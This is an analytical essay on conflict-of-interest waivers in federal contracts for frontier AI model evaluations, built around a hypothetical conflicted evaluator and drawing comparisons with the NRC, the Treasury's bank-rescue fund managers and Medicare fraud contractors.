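GAO has described its review in two ways. In the 2018 Jacobs decision, it said that the record must reasonably support a waiver, and it considered whether the command had abused its discretion. In *Accenture* and *Goldbelt*, it limited itself to the three formal points, which do not include whether the waiver serves the government's interest. A protester challenging a waiver that gave no reasons might still have an argument under the broader wording in Jacobs. PubKGroup's *Protester Claimed Agency Improperly Waived an OCI. Why Wasn't GAO Convinced?* reports that, in a protest by NTT DATA, GAO again upheld a waiver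 as independent of the investigation behind it.

A court might examine an agency's reasons more closely, but many losing bidders cannot take their case to one. The losing bidders for the Jacobs award could not go to the Court of Federal Claims because the award was an order under an existing contract rather than a new contract, according to Washington Technology's *Jacobs scores big to kick off 2018* (2018). Defense One notes that MAG was in the same position.

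GAO also generally cannot hear protests of orders of $10 million or less that civilian agencies place under contracts with several holders. If a civilian agency bought the area 5 evaluation as a $2.4 million order of this kind, a losing bidder would usually have nowhere to protest, so the official who signs the waiver might be the last person to examine it.

It is hard to find a waiver that GAO rejected. A waiver is most likely to fail on formal grounds, such as being signed by someone too junior or not mentioning a conflict. Even the catch-all in the Jacobs waiver remains untested, because the protesters accepted that the waiver's list covered all their allegations.

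An agency can also refuse to waive. According to the Court of Federal Claims, the trial court in *Turner*, the Army announced in March 2010 that it would follow GAO's recommendation and not waive the alleged conflicts of interest involving the Fort Benning hospital. Turner argued that the Army had not reasonably considered its request for a waiver. The government replied that no precedent required it to fully document such a decision. Turner won because the court found GAO's recommendation irrational, so the case is a poor guide to when a refusal would be unlawful.

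Agencies don't sign a waiver for every contract, even though waivers seem this safe. Seiden (2018), in *If Agencies Can Waive Conflicts of Interest, Why Don't They?*, asked Keith Szeliga, a partner at the law firm Sheppard Mullin, for the reason. Szeliga answered that most contracting officials believe in the conflict rules, that frequent waivers would look bad and might lead to tighter regulation, and that officials can usually find another way to hire the firm they want. Another lawyer, Lawrence Prosen, told Seiden that the Jacobs decision was "very government-friendly" and could let agencies avoid the rules.

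Szeliga's last point is less reassuring for frontier AI. An officer can often explain away a minor overlap between two technology contracts, but not a developer's support for the evaluator that tests its model. Agencies that buy these evaluations may need waivers more often, and fear of looking bad restrains them only if other people find out about the waivers.

### The 2025 draft and acceptable risk

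The unfinished OCI rule from DoD, GSA, and NASA would require every waiver to explain why other ways of dealing with the conflict are infeasible or inadequate. It would also let contracting officers accept some risks without a waiver.

| | Waiver under FAR 9.503 | Waiver under the draft | Accepting a risk under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Agency head or a designee, no lower than the head of the contracting activity | The same | Contracting officer, unless the agency requires higher approval |
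| Conflicts covered | All three types | All three types, if other methods are not adequate or feasible | Impaired objectivity only |
| Main test | Applying the rule would not be in the government's interest | The waiver is in the government's interest | The expected benefit outweighs the risk, and the risk is manageable |
| Other remedies | No explanation needed | Written explanation of why they fail | The officer should normally use them too |
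| Classes of contracts | Not mentioned | Prohibited | Not mentioned |

The ban on waivers for classes of contracts would prevent an agency from excusing one evaluator, or all evaluators, for a whole testing program. The codified phrase "in a particular situation" implies the same limit, but less clearly.

Under the draft, a risk is manageable if it is minimal after mitigation or if the agency has sufficient oversight controls. Because either condition is enough, an agency that trusts its own oversight could accept a risk well above minimal. DoD, GSA, and NASA give unfair competitive advantage as their example of a conflict that would still need a waiver, because an officer could never accept that risk. Impaired objectivity is the most serious concern in AI evaluation, but an officer could usually accept that risk without a waiver.

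There is a good case for this flexibility because biased advice mainly harms the agency that pays for it, and an agency may reasonably prefer a good evaluation with some bias to a poor one without any. The officer who knows the contract can also decide faster than a senior official. The buyer should not be able to excuse an unfair advantage lightly, because it harms other bidders.

The best argument for the draft may be that it lets officers be candid. Currently, an officer who cannot honestly find that mitigation is adequate has to seek a waiver or lose the contractor, so the officer is tempted to conclude that the conflict never existed. In most of the waiver protests, the agency had first concluded that there was no conflict. Under the draft, the officer could write that some bias will remain and explain why the agency can accept it. GAO might also examine that explanation more closely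 than it examines a waiver, since it normally asks whether an officer's conflict analysis was reasonable.

But the officer who needs the contract would also be judging whether its risks are acceptable. With so few evaluators available, the officer would be under pressure to accept the risks every time, and "sufficient oversight" is easy to claim. A bad AI evaluation may also harm people well beyond the buyer, for example if a power company relies on a finding that a model cannot break into its network. And if each officer accepts one risk at a time, senior officials may not notice that the agency has hired the same conflicted evaluator five times.

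The flexibility seems worth having for most advisory contracts, but the objections are stronger for evaluations used to decide whether a frontier model is dangerous. If the rule takes effect, agencies that buy such evaluations should use their option to require approval from someone above the contracting officer.

### A waiver for area 5

An agency can meet the draft's stricter waiver requirements now. Suppose the officer has repeated the market count, Center E cannot learn the work in time, no foreign institute can help, and X plans to release its model in summer 2027. Nonprofit D has the least serious conflict of the four organizations that can do area 5, so the officer asks for a waiver that names D.

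The table outlines the document. "Required" means required by FAR 9.503.

| Element | What the waiver for D could contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The contracting officer's written request, signed by the head of the contracting activity or someone more senior | Required |
| Extent of the conflict | D uses $600,000 of X's computing credits a year and may lose them if it displeases X. It could favor X when it chooses tests, draws out abilities, scores answers and words the finding. | Required |
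| Government's interest | Enforcing the rule would leave the agency with no finding on area 5 before the model's release. | Required |
| Rule waived | The duty to avoid, neutralize or mitigate a significant conflict before award, only as it concerns D's credits from X | Good practice; some supplements require it |
| Scope | Area 5 and one named version of X's model, with no later orders | Good practice |
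| Why other remedies fail | The dated market count, Center E's answer, the worse conflicts of A, B and C, and D's failure to find other support for its remaining research | Good practice; some supplements and the draft require it |
| Legal advice | Counsel's written opinion | Good practice; some supplements require it |
| Safeguards | Computing from another supplier, a minimum set of tests written by the agency, daily delivery of the logs, reruns and two outside reviewers | Good practice |
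| Remaining risk | X would still provide $450,000 of credits a year for D's other work, and the reviewers might miss a test that D left out. | Good practice |
| Reopening | The officer reviews the waiver if X changes the credits, offers D money or discusses jobs with its staff. | Good practice |
| End date | The day the agency accepts the final report, or July 31, 2027, whichever comes first | Good practice |
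| Disclosure | The first page of D's report mentions the credits and the waiver. | Good practice |

A waiver with only the first three elements would probably survive a protest, but the approving official could not learn from it whether the officer had tried anything else or how much bias was likely to remain.

The safeguards would add $150,000 for computing, $90,000 for reruns and $80,000 for reviewers, raising the cost of area 5 by about 13%, from $2.4 million to $2.72 million. If the agency cannot afford the safeguards, the officer should say so in the request, because the official would then be approving a larger risk.

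Firm A may object that the agency is waiving D's conflict but not A's. FAR 9.503 does not require an agency to treat every conflicted bidder alike, but the request should explain the difference, which is that X pays A $12 million a year in cash and A would have a severe conflict even with a firewall. If A would otherwise win the competition, the officer must also tell A why the agency is withholding the award and consider its response.

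The agency should sign the waiver before it awards the contract. GAO would accept a later signature, but by then D might already have chosen the tests, and the agency would have less power to insist on safeguards. It would also help if someone outside the buying office approved the waiver, such as the official who will have to act on D's findings and so has the most to lose if they are wrong.

The end date limits what the official approves. If the testing runs past July, the officer would have to make a new request with a new market count, and Center E might be ready by then. A renewal should need better reasons than the original request, because the agency will have had several more months to find or train an alternative.

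Disclosure matters most to readers of D's report who have not seen the contract file. They need to know about the credits to treat a reassuring finding more cautiously than an alarming one.

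## How agencies handled scarce expertise in nuclear safety, the bank rescue and Medicare

To grant a waiver like the one for Nonprofit D, an agency must judge that no unconflicted evaluator can do the work and that its own checks will catch most of the bias. Agencies have too little experience with frontier AI to show whether they make these judgments well, but they have faced similar problems in other fields. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes advice from engineers who also work for the power companies it regulates. In 2009 the Treasury hired investment firms to buy mortgage securities that they could also trade for other clients. Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for older Americans, hired companies owned by health insurers to investigate fraud.

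### The NRC's waiver test

Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its own conflict-of-interest law in 1978, when it added section 170A to the Atomic Energy Act. The section, titled *Conflicts of interest relating to contracts and other arrangements* in the U.S. Code, requires the NRC to make prospective contractors disclose their interests. The NRC's *Part 2009* implements this requirement, takes precedence over FAR subpart 9.5 and is stricter in several ways.

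A bidder must tell the NRC if it advises a regulated company in the same technical area. It may also have to describe the private contract's tasks and dates and give a knowledgeable contact's telephone number. When deciding whether a conflict exists, NRC officials must not count in a firm's favor its reputation or any safeguards the NRC could add later.

The rule includes worked examples, which are more specific than anything in the FAR about a contractor's private clients.

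| The firm's other work | What the NRC would normally do |
|---|---|
| Similar analysis for the manufacturer of the reactor, when other qualified firms are available | Hire another firm, without considering a waiver |
| Unrelated projects for several power companies | Hire the firm, but bar it from similar work for the reactor's developer during the contract |
| A $100,000 job moving spent fuel for a company whose plant the firm is reviewing under a $5 million NRC contract | Let the firm seek the job |
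| A $100 million turbine project at a plant where the NRC wants $75,000 of help with an inspection | Refuse to hire the firm |
| A power company's request for the same analysis that the firm has just done for the NRC at another of the company's sites | Make the firm wait a year |

The NRC sets no revenue threshold, but it considers the subject and value of a contractor's private work. The spent-fuel job is in a different technical area from the NRC contract and is worth only 2% as much. The turbine project is also unrelated to the inspection contract, but it is worth more than 1,300 times as much, so the NRC would worry about the firm's loyalty to its private client.

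Firm A would fail on both counts, because it does the same kind of testing for Developer X, and each year X pays it five times what area 5 is worth. D is harder to place because its $600,000 of credits equal a quarter of the area 5 price, which is between the two NRC examples.

Using separate divisions does not resolve the conflict either. In another example, one division of a company wants to help the NRC review license applications while a second division does similar work for an applicant. The NRC would turn the company down unless the agency had no reasonable alternative and obtained a waiver.

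The waiver test differs most from FAR 9.503. The NRC may waive its policy only when:

- the work is vital to its program
- only a contractor with a possible conflict can do the work satisfactorily
- the NRC can neutralize the conflict through contract terms or technical review and supervision

An NRC contracting officer needs the agreement of the program office's director and legal counsel before seeking a waiver. The senior procurement executive then has to recommend it, and the executive director for operations decides whether the waiver is in the best interest of the United States. The NRC must put the justification and approval in its Public Document Room.

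A waiver therefore requires a shortage of experts, but a shortage alone is not enough. In the NRC's example, only one acceptable firm offers to help revise guidance on respiratory protection, and that firm also writes and runs respiratory protection programs for nuclear plants. The NRC may grant a waiver, but it has to document how it will guard against bias.

D's waiver might not meet these conditions. Area 5 could be vital, and no unconflicted organization can do it, but the outside reviewers might not notice if D left out a test. An official who read "neutralize" strictly would therefore have to refuse the waiver. Agencies without their own experts are the least likely to meet the third condition, even though they are the ones most likely to need a waiver.

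### A looser rule for national laboratories

National laboratories may advise the NRC on a technology while working on it for the Energy Department or a company. The NRC's conflict rule does not cover its agreements with other government agencies, for which it uses separate procedures.

Congress went further in 2005, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's 2017 edition, and let the NRC contract with the Energy Department, or with the operator of one of the department's facilities, despite a conflict. The Code requires the NRC to determine that it cannot mitigate the conflict and that "adequate justification exists" to proceed anyway.

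The NRC can hire a conflicted private firm only if it can neutralize the conflict, but to use this exception for a laboratory, it must find that mitigation is impossible. There is a reasonable case for treating laboratories differently, because the Energy Department oversees them and some of their equipment is hard to find elsewhere. But the exception doesn't expressly require the NRC to show that no other organization could do the work.

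Congress added the exception after the strict law had been in force for 27 years. The timing suggests that an agency may struggle to apply a strict rule to its most specialized advisers, although Congress gave no reason in the amendment.

The NRC's rule shows what an agency can demand, but not how often the NRC grants waivers in practice or how well its reviewers detect bias. The NRC has to file waivers publicly, so a researcher could at least count them and compare the safeguards.

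### Why the Treasury rejected a firewall

By early 2009, banks held large amounts of mortgage-backed securities that few investors would buy. The Treasury created the Public-Private Investment Program to restart the market for them. For every dollar that an investment firm raised privately, the Treasury put in another dollar and lent up to two more. The firm decided what to buy. The Treasury chose nine firms, whose funds could spend almost $30 billion.

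These firms also managed other funds that could trade the same securities, and so few people were trading that a single manager could influence prices. Neil Barofsky was the special inspector general for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the bank rescue that included the program. He saw a danger that a manager might overpay with the government-backed fund's money, or use confidential information from that fund to benefit its other business.

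Barofsky urged the Treasury to require a firewall between the staff who invested for the government-backed fund and those who managed the firm's other funds. Barofsky (2009), in *Statement of Neil Barofsky*, gave these reasons:

- The government, including the Treasury itself, had required similar firewalls in other parts of the rescue.
- Three of the nine managers already worked behind such firewalls in those programs.
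- Large profits in a manager's other funds would damage public trust, even if the manager had broken no rule.
- Without a firewall, the Treasury would seem to be favoring a few chosen firms.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, quoted this argument in *New Reports and Testimony from TARP Watchdog* and urged the Treasury to take every possible step against conflicts.

In its *Summary of Conflicts of Interest Rules and Ethical Guidelines*, the U.S. Treasury said that it had adopted outside recommendations wherever it judged them feasible, and that it wanted to protect taxpayers while attracting private money and expertise to a frozen market. The document did not explain why a firewall was infeasible. The Treasury had rejected a related proposal, for a power to remove private investors from the funds, because it thought this would deter participation.

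A firewall would have forced a firm with one outstanding manager either to move that person to the government-backed fund, leaving its other clients worse off, or to give the government someone else. Firm A would face the same choice with the engineers who know X's models best. Three firms already had firewalls, which shows that some could handle this, but a smaller firm might not have had enough staff for two good teams.

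Instead of a firewall, the Treasury required other safeguards:

- A government-backed fund could not trade these securities with the manager's affiliates, the program's other funds, or any investor that had supplied at least 10% of its private money.
- The manager had to invest at least $20 million of its own money in the fund.
- An independent compliance department had to report the firm's holdings of these securities across all its funds.
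- The Treasury and the special inspector general could audit the firm every year and at other times.
- The fund could not trade through a broker that belonged to the manager's group.

Congress also called for strict conflict-of-interest rules in the *Public-Private Investment Program Improvement and Oversight Act of 2009*. The rules were to be made in consultation with the special inspector general, Neil Barofsky, but this did not give him a veto over the Treasury's decision.

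### The October 2009 trades

The missing firewall soon caused a problem. The inspector general's report, excerpted in The Economic Populist's *SIGTARP January 2010 Report*, describes a manager who ran both a government-backed fund and another of the firm's funds. In late October 2009, after a rating agency downgraded a mortgage security, the manager sold the other fund's holding to a dealer. Within minutes, the manager bought the same amount back from the dealer for the government-backed fund at a slightly higher price. The manager bought more later that day at the original price.

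The Treasury's ban on trades between a manager's funds did not clearly cover this, because the security had passed through a dealer. The *Quarterly Report to Congress* (2010) from SIGTARP, the special inspector general's office, called the episode a "direct result" of the Treasury's refusal to require firewalls and called that refusal a "material deficiency" in the program.

SIGTARP was probably right about the cause, since a firewall would have given the two funds different managers. But it had not shown that the government lost money or that the manager meant to favor the other fund. Some funds have to sell a security after a downgrade, and that security could still be a sensible purchase for a fund with different rules. SIGTARP was still reviewing the trades when it published the report.

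A firewall would have left the firm's own interest in place, as it would at Firm A. But it suited this program better than it would suit an AI evaluation, because much of the program's risk came from the misuse of information.

### Whether the Treasury needed such large firms

The Treasury's insistence on large managers may have made managers seem scarcer than they were. It received 141 applications, according to SIGTARP's audit *Selecting Fund Managers for the Legacy Securities Public-Private Investment Program* (October 2010). The Treasury's published criteria included at least $10 billion in assets under management, but two-thirds of the managers it chose did not meet that one.

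Managers also had to show that they could raise $500 million privately. Thirteen applications did not address this requirement. The Treasury advanced the ten from firms that mentioned managing at least $7.5 billion and rejected the three from firms that mentioned $1 billion to $3 billion. It later waived the $500 million target for two chosen managers that missed it.

SIGTARP found the selection well documented and the process reasonable for finding larger firms, but concluded that the criteria might have deterred or excluded qualified smaller managers. The Treasury strongly disagreed with some of SIGTARP's conclusions but did not specify its objections.

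Some evidence suggested that expertise really was scarce. In May 2009, POGO (2009) quoted Bloomberg describing BlackRock as the "dominant player" in pricing distressed assets. BlackRock was reportedly already managing $130 billion of troubled assets for the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. Its chief executive, Larry Fink, denied that also buying such assets would create a conflict and said BlackRock received no inside information.

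The Treasury had also asked BlackRock, PIMCO and TCW for advice on the program's structure before inviting applications. All three reached the final stage, where the Treasury chose BlackRock and TCW, and PIMCO withdrew. The Treasury kept no record of its communications with the three firms, so outsiders could not easily check whether their advice had favored large firms. The program did not have to follow the FAR, but seeking advice from future applicants carried the same risk of biased ground rules. An agency that asks leading AI evaluators how to design a testing contract should record their advice and publish it before asking for bids.

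The U.S. Treasury chose TCW, a large firm, but closed its fund in January 2010 after TCW's chief investment officer left. The Treasury reported no loss. AI evaluation contracts carry a similar risk because they may depend on a few engineers, even at a large firm.

By October 2010, SIGTARP had started a separate audit of the Treasury's controls on conflicts. The selection audit did not examine whether managers' trades had favored their other funds.

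### Medicare's conflicted investigators

The Medicare case involved impaired objectivity, the type of conflict that matters most in AI evaluation. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, hired a Zone Program Integrity Contractor for each of seven zones to look for fraud and waste. A contractor owned by an insurer might avoid investigating that insurer's Medicare plans.

Three senators asked for a review of such conflicts. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Conflicts and Financial Relationships Among Potential Zone Program Integrity Contractors* (2012) examined 18 bids in five zones, along with 85 subcontractor entries. (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS.) The bids came from only 12 companies, many with close ties to the companies whose work they might check:

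- Seven belonged to health insurers that offered private Medicare plans.
- Eight processed Medicare claims or had a parent or sister company that did.
- Six already had contracts with CMS to look for fraud.
- Eight had subcontracting agreements with other bidders.

The bidders, their subcontractors and CMS identified 1,935 conflicts, of which they treated 16 as actual and 1,919 as only possible. All 16 actual conflicts involved impaired objectivity, and 14 arose from ties to companies that sponsored private Medicare health or drug plans.

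These totals are a poor measure of how much bias to expect. One subcontractor, which worked with three of the winning bidders, accounted for 1,231 of the possible conflicts. It reported its contracts with hospitals and other providers as possible conflicts in two zones, but listed such contracts in a third zone without calling them conflicts. CMS attributed the high total to its own efforts to make companies aware of the issue.

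The five winning bids had 10 of the 16 actual conflicts. CMS examined the leading bids more closely, so it may have found more conflicts in them even if the winners were no more conflicted than the losers.

### Mitigation and missing disclosures in Medicare

Bidders and subcontractors, with occasional suggestions from CMS, proposed 2,511 remedies. Some conflicts had more than one.

| Remedy | Number | Share |
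|---|---|---|
| Limits on sharing information and resources inside the company | 1,567 | 62.4% |
| Separate corporate or management structures | 501 | 20.0% |
| Limits on the work, including recusal | 378 | 15.1% |
| Ending the conflicting relationship | 26 | 1.0% |
| Using a subcontractor or another zone's contractor | 25 | 1.0% |
| Selling a business | 11 | 0.4% |
| Audits | 3 | 0.1% |

More than four-fifths of the remedies were barriers inside companies, which do little about impaired objectivity. The totals may exaggerate how many companies chose barriers, since one company could have proposed the same barrier for hundreds of possible conflicts. Still, remedies that would have removed a company's interest or moved the work elsewhere were rare.

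Limiting what a contractor worked on could be more effective. Some bidders would look for fraud only in zones where their parent companies did not offer Medicare plans.

CMS considered all 16 actual conflicts mitigated, so it needed no waivers. Its judgment was not always reliable. In January 2010, GAO sustained two protests over awards to AdvanceMed, whose parent company sold technology services to sponsors of Medicare drug plans. AdvanceMed's mitigation plan had "no details explaining how any of the plans would work", according to a passage the inspector general quoted. CMS let AdvanceMed write a more detailed plan and then approved it.

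The disclosures had large gaps. Two bidders and 32 subcontractors gave no information about their financial interests in other companies, and another 7 bidders and 32 subcontractors gave incomplete information. Fifteen subcontractors never submitted the required conflict certificate, although none of them was on a winning team. The companies reported 173 conflicts without saying whether they were actual or potential.

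CMS made its review of about 10,000 pages harder by having no written review policy or standard form and by not clearly defining the difference between actual and possible conflicts. The inspector general recommended fixing these problems. CMS agreed, though only partly on how to classify conflicts. It was still working on its response in late 2014, according to *Big Changes on the Horizon for ZPIC Contractors* (Whytsell, 2014), an article on the law firm Jackson Kelly's website.

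An agency buying AI evaluations could avoid much of this by giving every bidder the same one-page form for its ties to developers.

The inspector general counted conflicts and remedies but did not verify the information CMS supplied or look for bias in the contractors' investigations. CMS audited the contractors every year for compliance with the conflict rules, not for leniency toward affiliates.

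Other reviews measured the contractors' output. GAO found that CMS paid them about $108 million in 2012 and that they reported saving Medicare more than $250 million. These figures could be just as high if a contractor had never investigated its parent company. The HHS Office of Inspector General also found, in *Zone Program Integrity Contractors' Data Issues Hinder Effective Oversight*, that CMS's workload data were neither accurate nor uniform.

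With better data, CMS could have looked for bias directly. Suppose a contractor referred 4% of unrelated health care providers to law enforcement but only 1% of its parent company's clients. The clients might be more honest, so CMS would need to have another zone's contractor reinvestigate a sample of them. If the second contractor found far more fraud than the first had, CMS would have good evidence of bias or poor work.

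### How well the comparison fits AI evaluation

The agencies differed most in how seriously they tested the claim that experts were scarce.

| | NRC | Treasury | CMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was scarcity shown? | The rule requires it before a private firm gets a waiver, but the laboratory exception has no such requirement | Partly assumed, since 141 firms applied and size criteria may have excluded good ones | Assumed, although CMS had bids from 12 companies |
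| Main remedy | Exclusion, or a waiver with safeguards | Trading limits, managers' own money, reporting and audit rights | Mitigation plans, mostly with barriers inside companies |
| Did anyone measure bias? | The rule does not require it | SIGTARP reviewed one series of suspect trades | The 2012 review did not try |

The clearest similarity with AI evaluation is that people often learned the necessary skills in the industry they were later supposed to judge. The agencies also tended to rely on firms they already knew. Half of the Medicare bidders had existing fraud contracts, and the Treasury had already picked four of its nine fund managers for a rescue plan it abandoned in 2008. A federal agency could easily rely on the evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic already use.

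The nuclear comparison fits frontier AI less well in the number of clients and the pace of change. An engineer can work for one power company and advise the NRC about another's reactor, but there are few frontier developers, and an evaluator may have ties to most of them. A one-year wait between jobs is also easier to accept when a reactor runs for decades than when a developer replaces its model within months.

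The NRC also has specialist staff who can supervise a contractor, and legal power over the plants it licenses. An agency that gets access to a model through a voluntary agreement has much less power to demand evidence. It could copy the NRC's first two waiver conditions now, but to meet the third it would need reviewers who could recognize a weak test.

A fund manager's work is easier to check than an AI evaluator's. The Treasury could compare what a manager paid for a security with other prices that day, but there is no similar record of the tests an AI evaluator never considered.

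The Treasury's requirement that managers invest their own money is also hard to copy. An agency could hold back 10% of D's fee and pay it six months after the model's release, unless someone had found a danger that D should have caught. This would give D a reason to look harder, but also a reason to exaggerate, because it would lose none of its fee for a false alarm. The holdback would also break the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that payment must not depend on the findings.

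Medicare's conflicts most resemble those in AI evaluation, but its work was easier to divide. CMS had several contractors with similar skills, so one could take over another's conflicted cases. It also had huge numbers of claims to search for patterns. The agency in the AI example has one model to test and no unconflicted substitute for area 5. It could not learn much about D's bias from a single report, but it could start keeping comparable records of every evaluation it buys and of any dangers that others later find in the same models.
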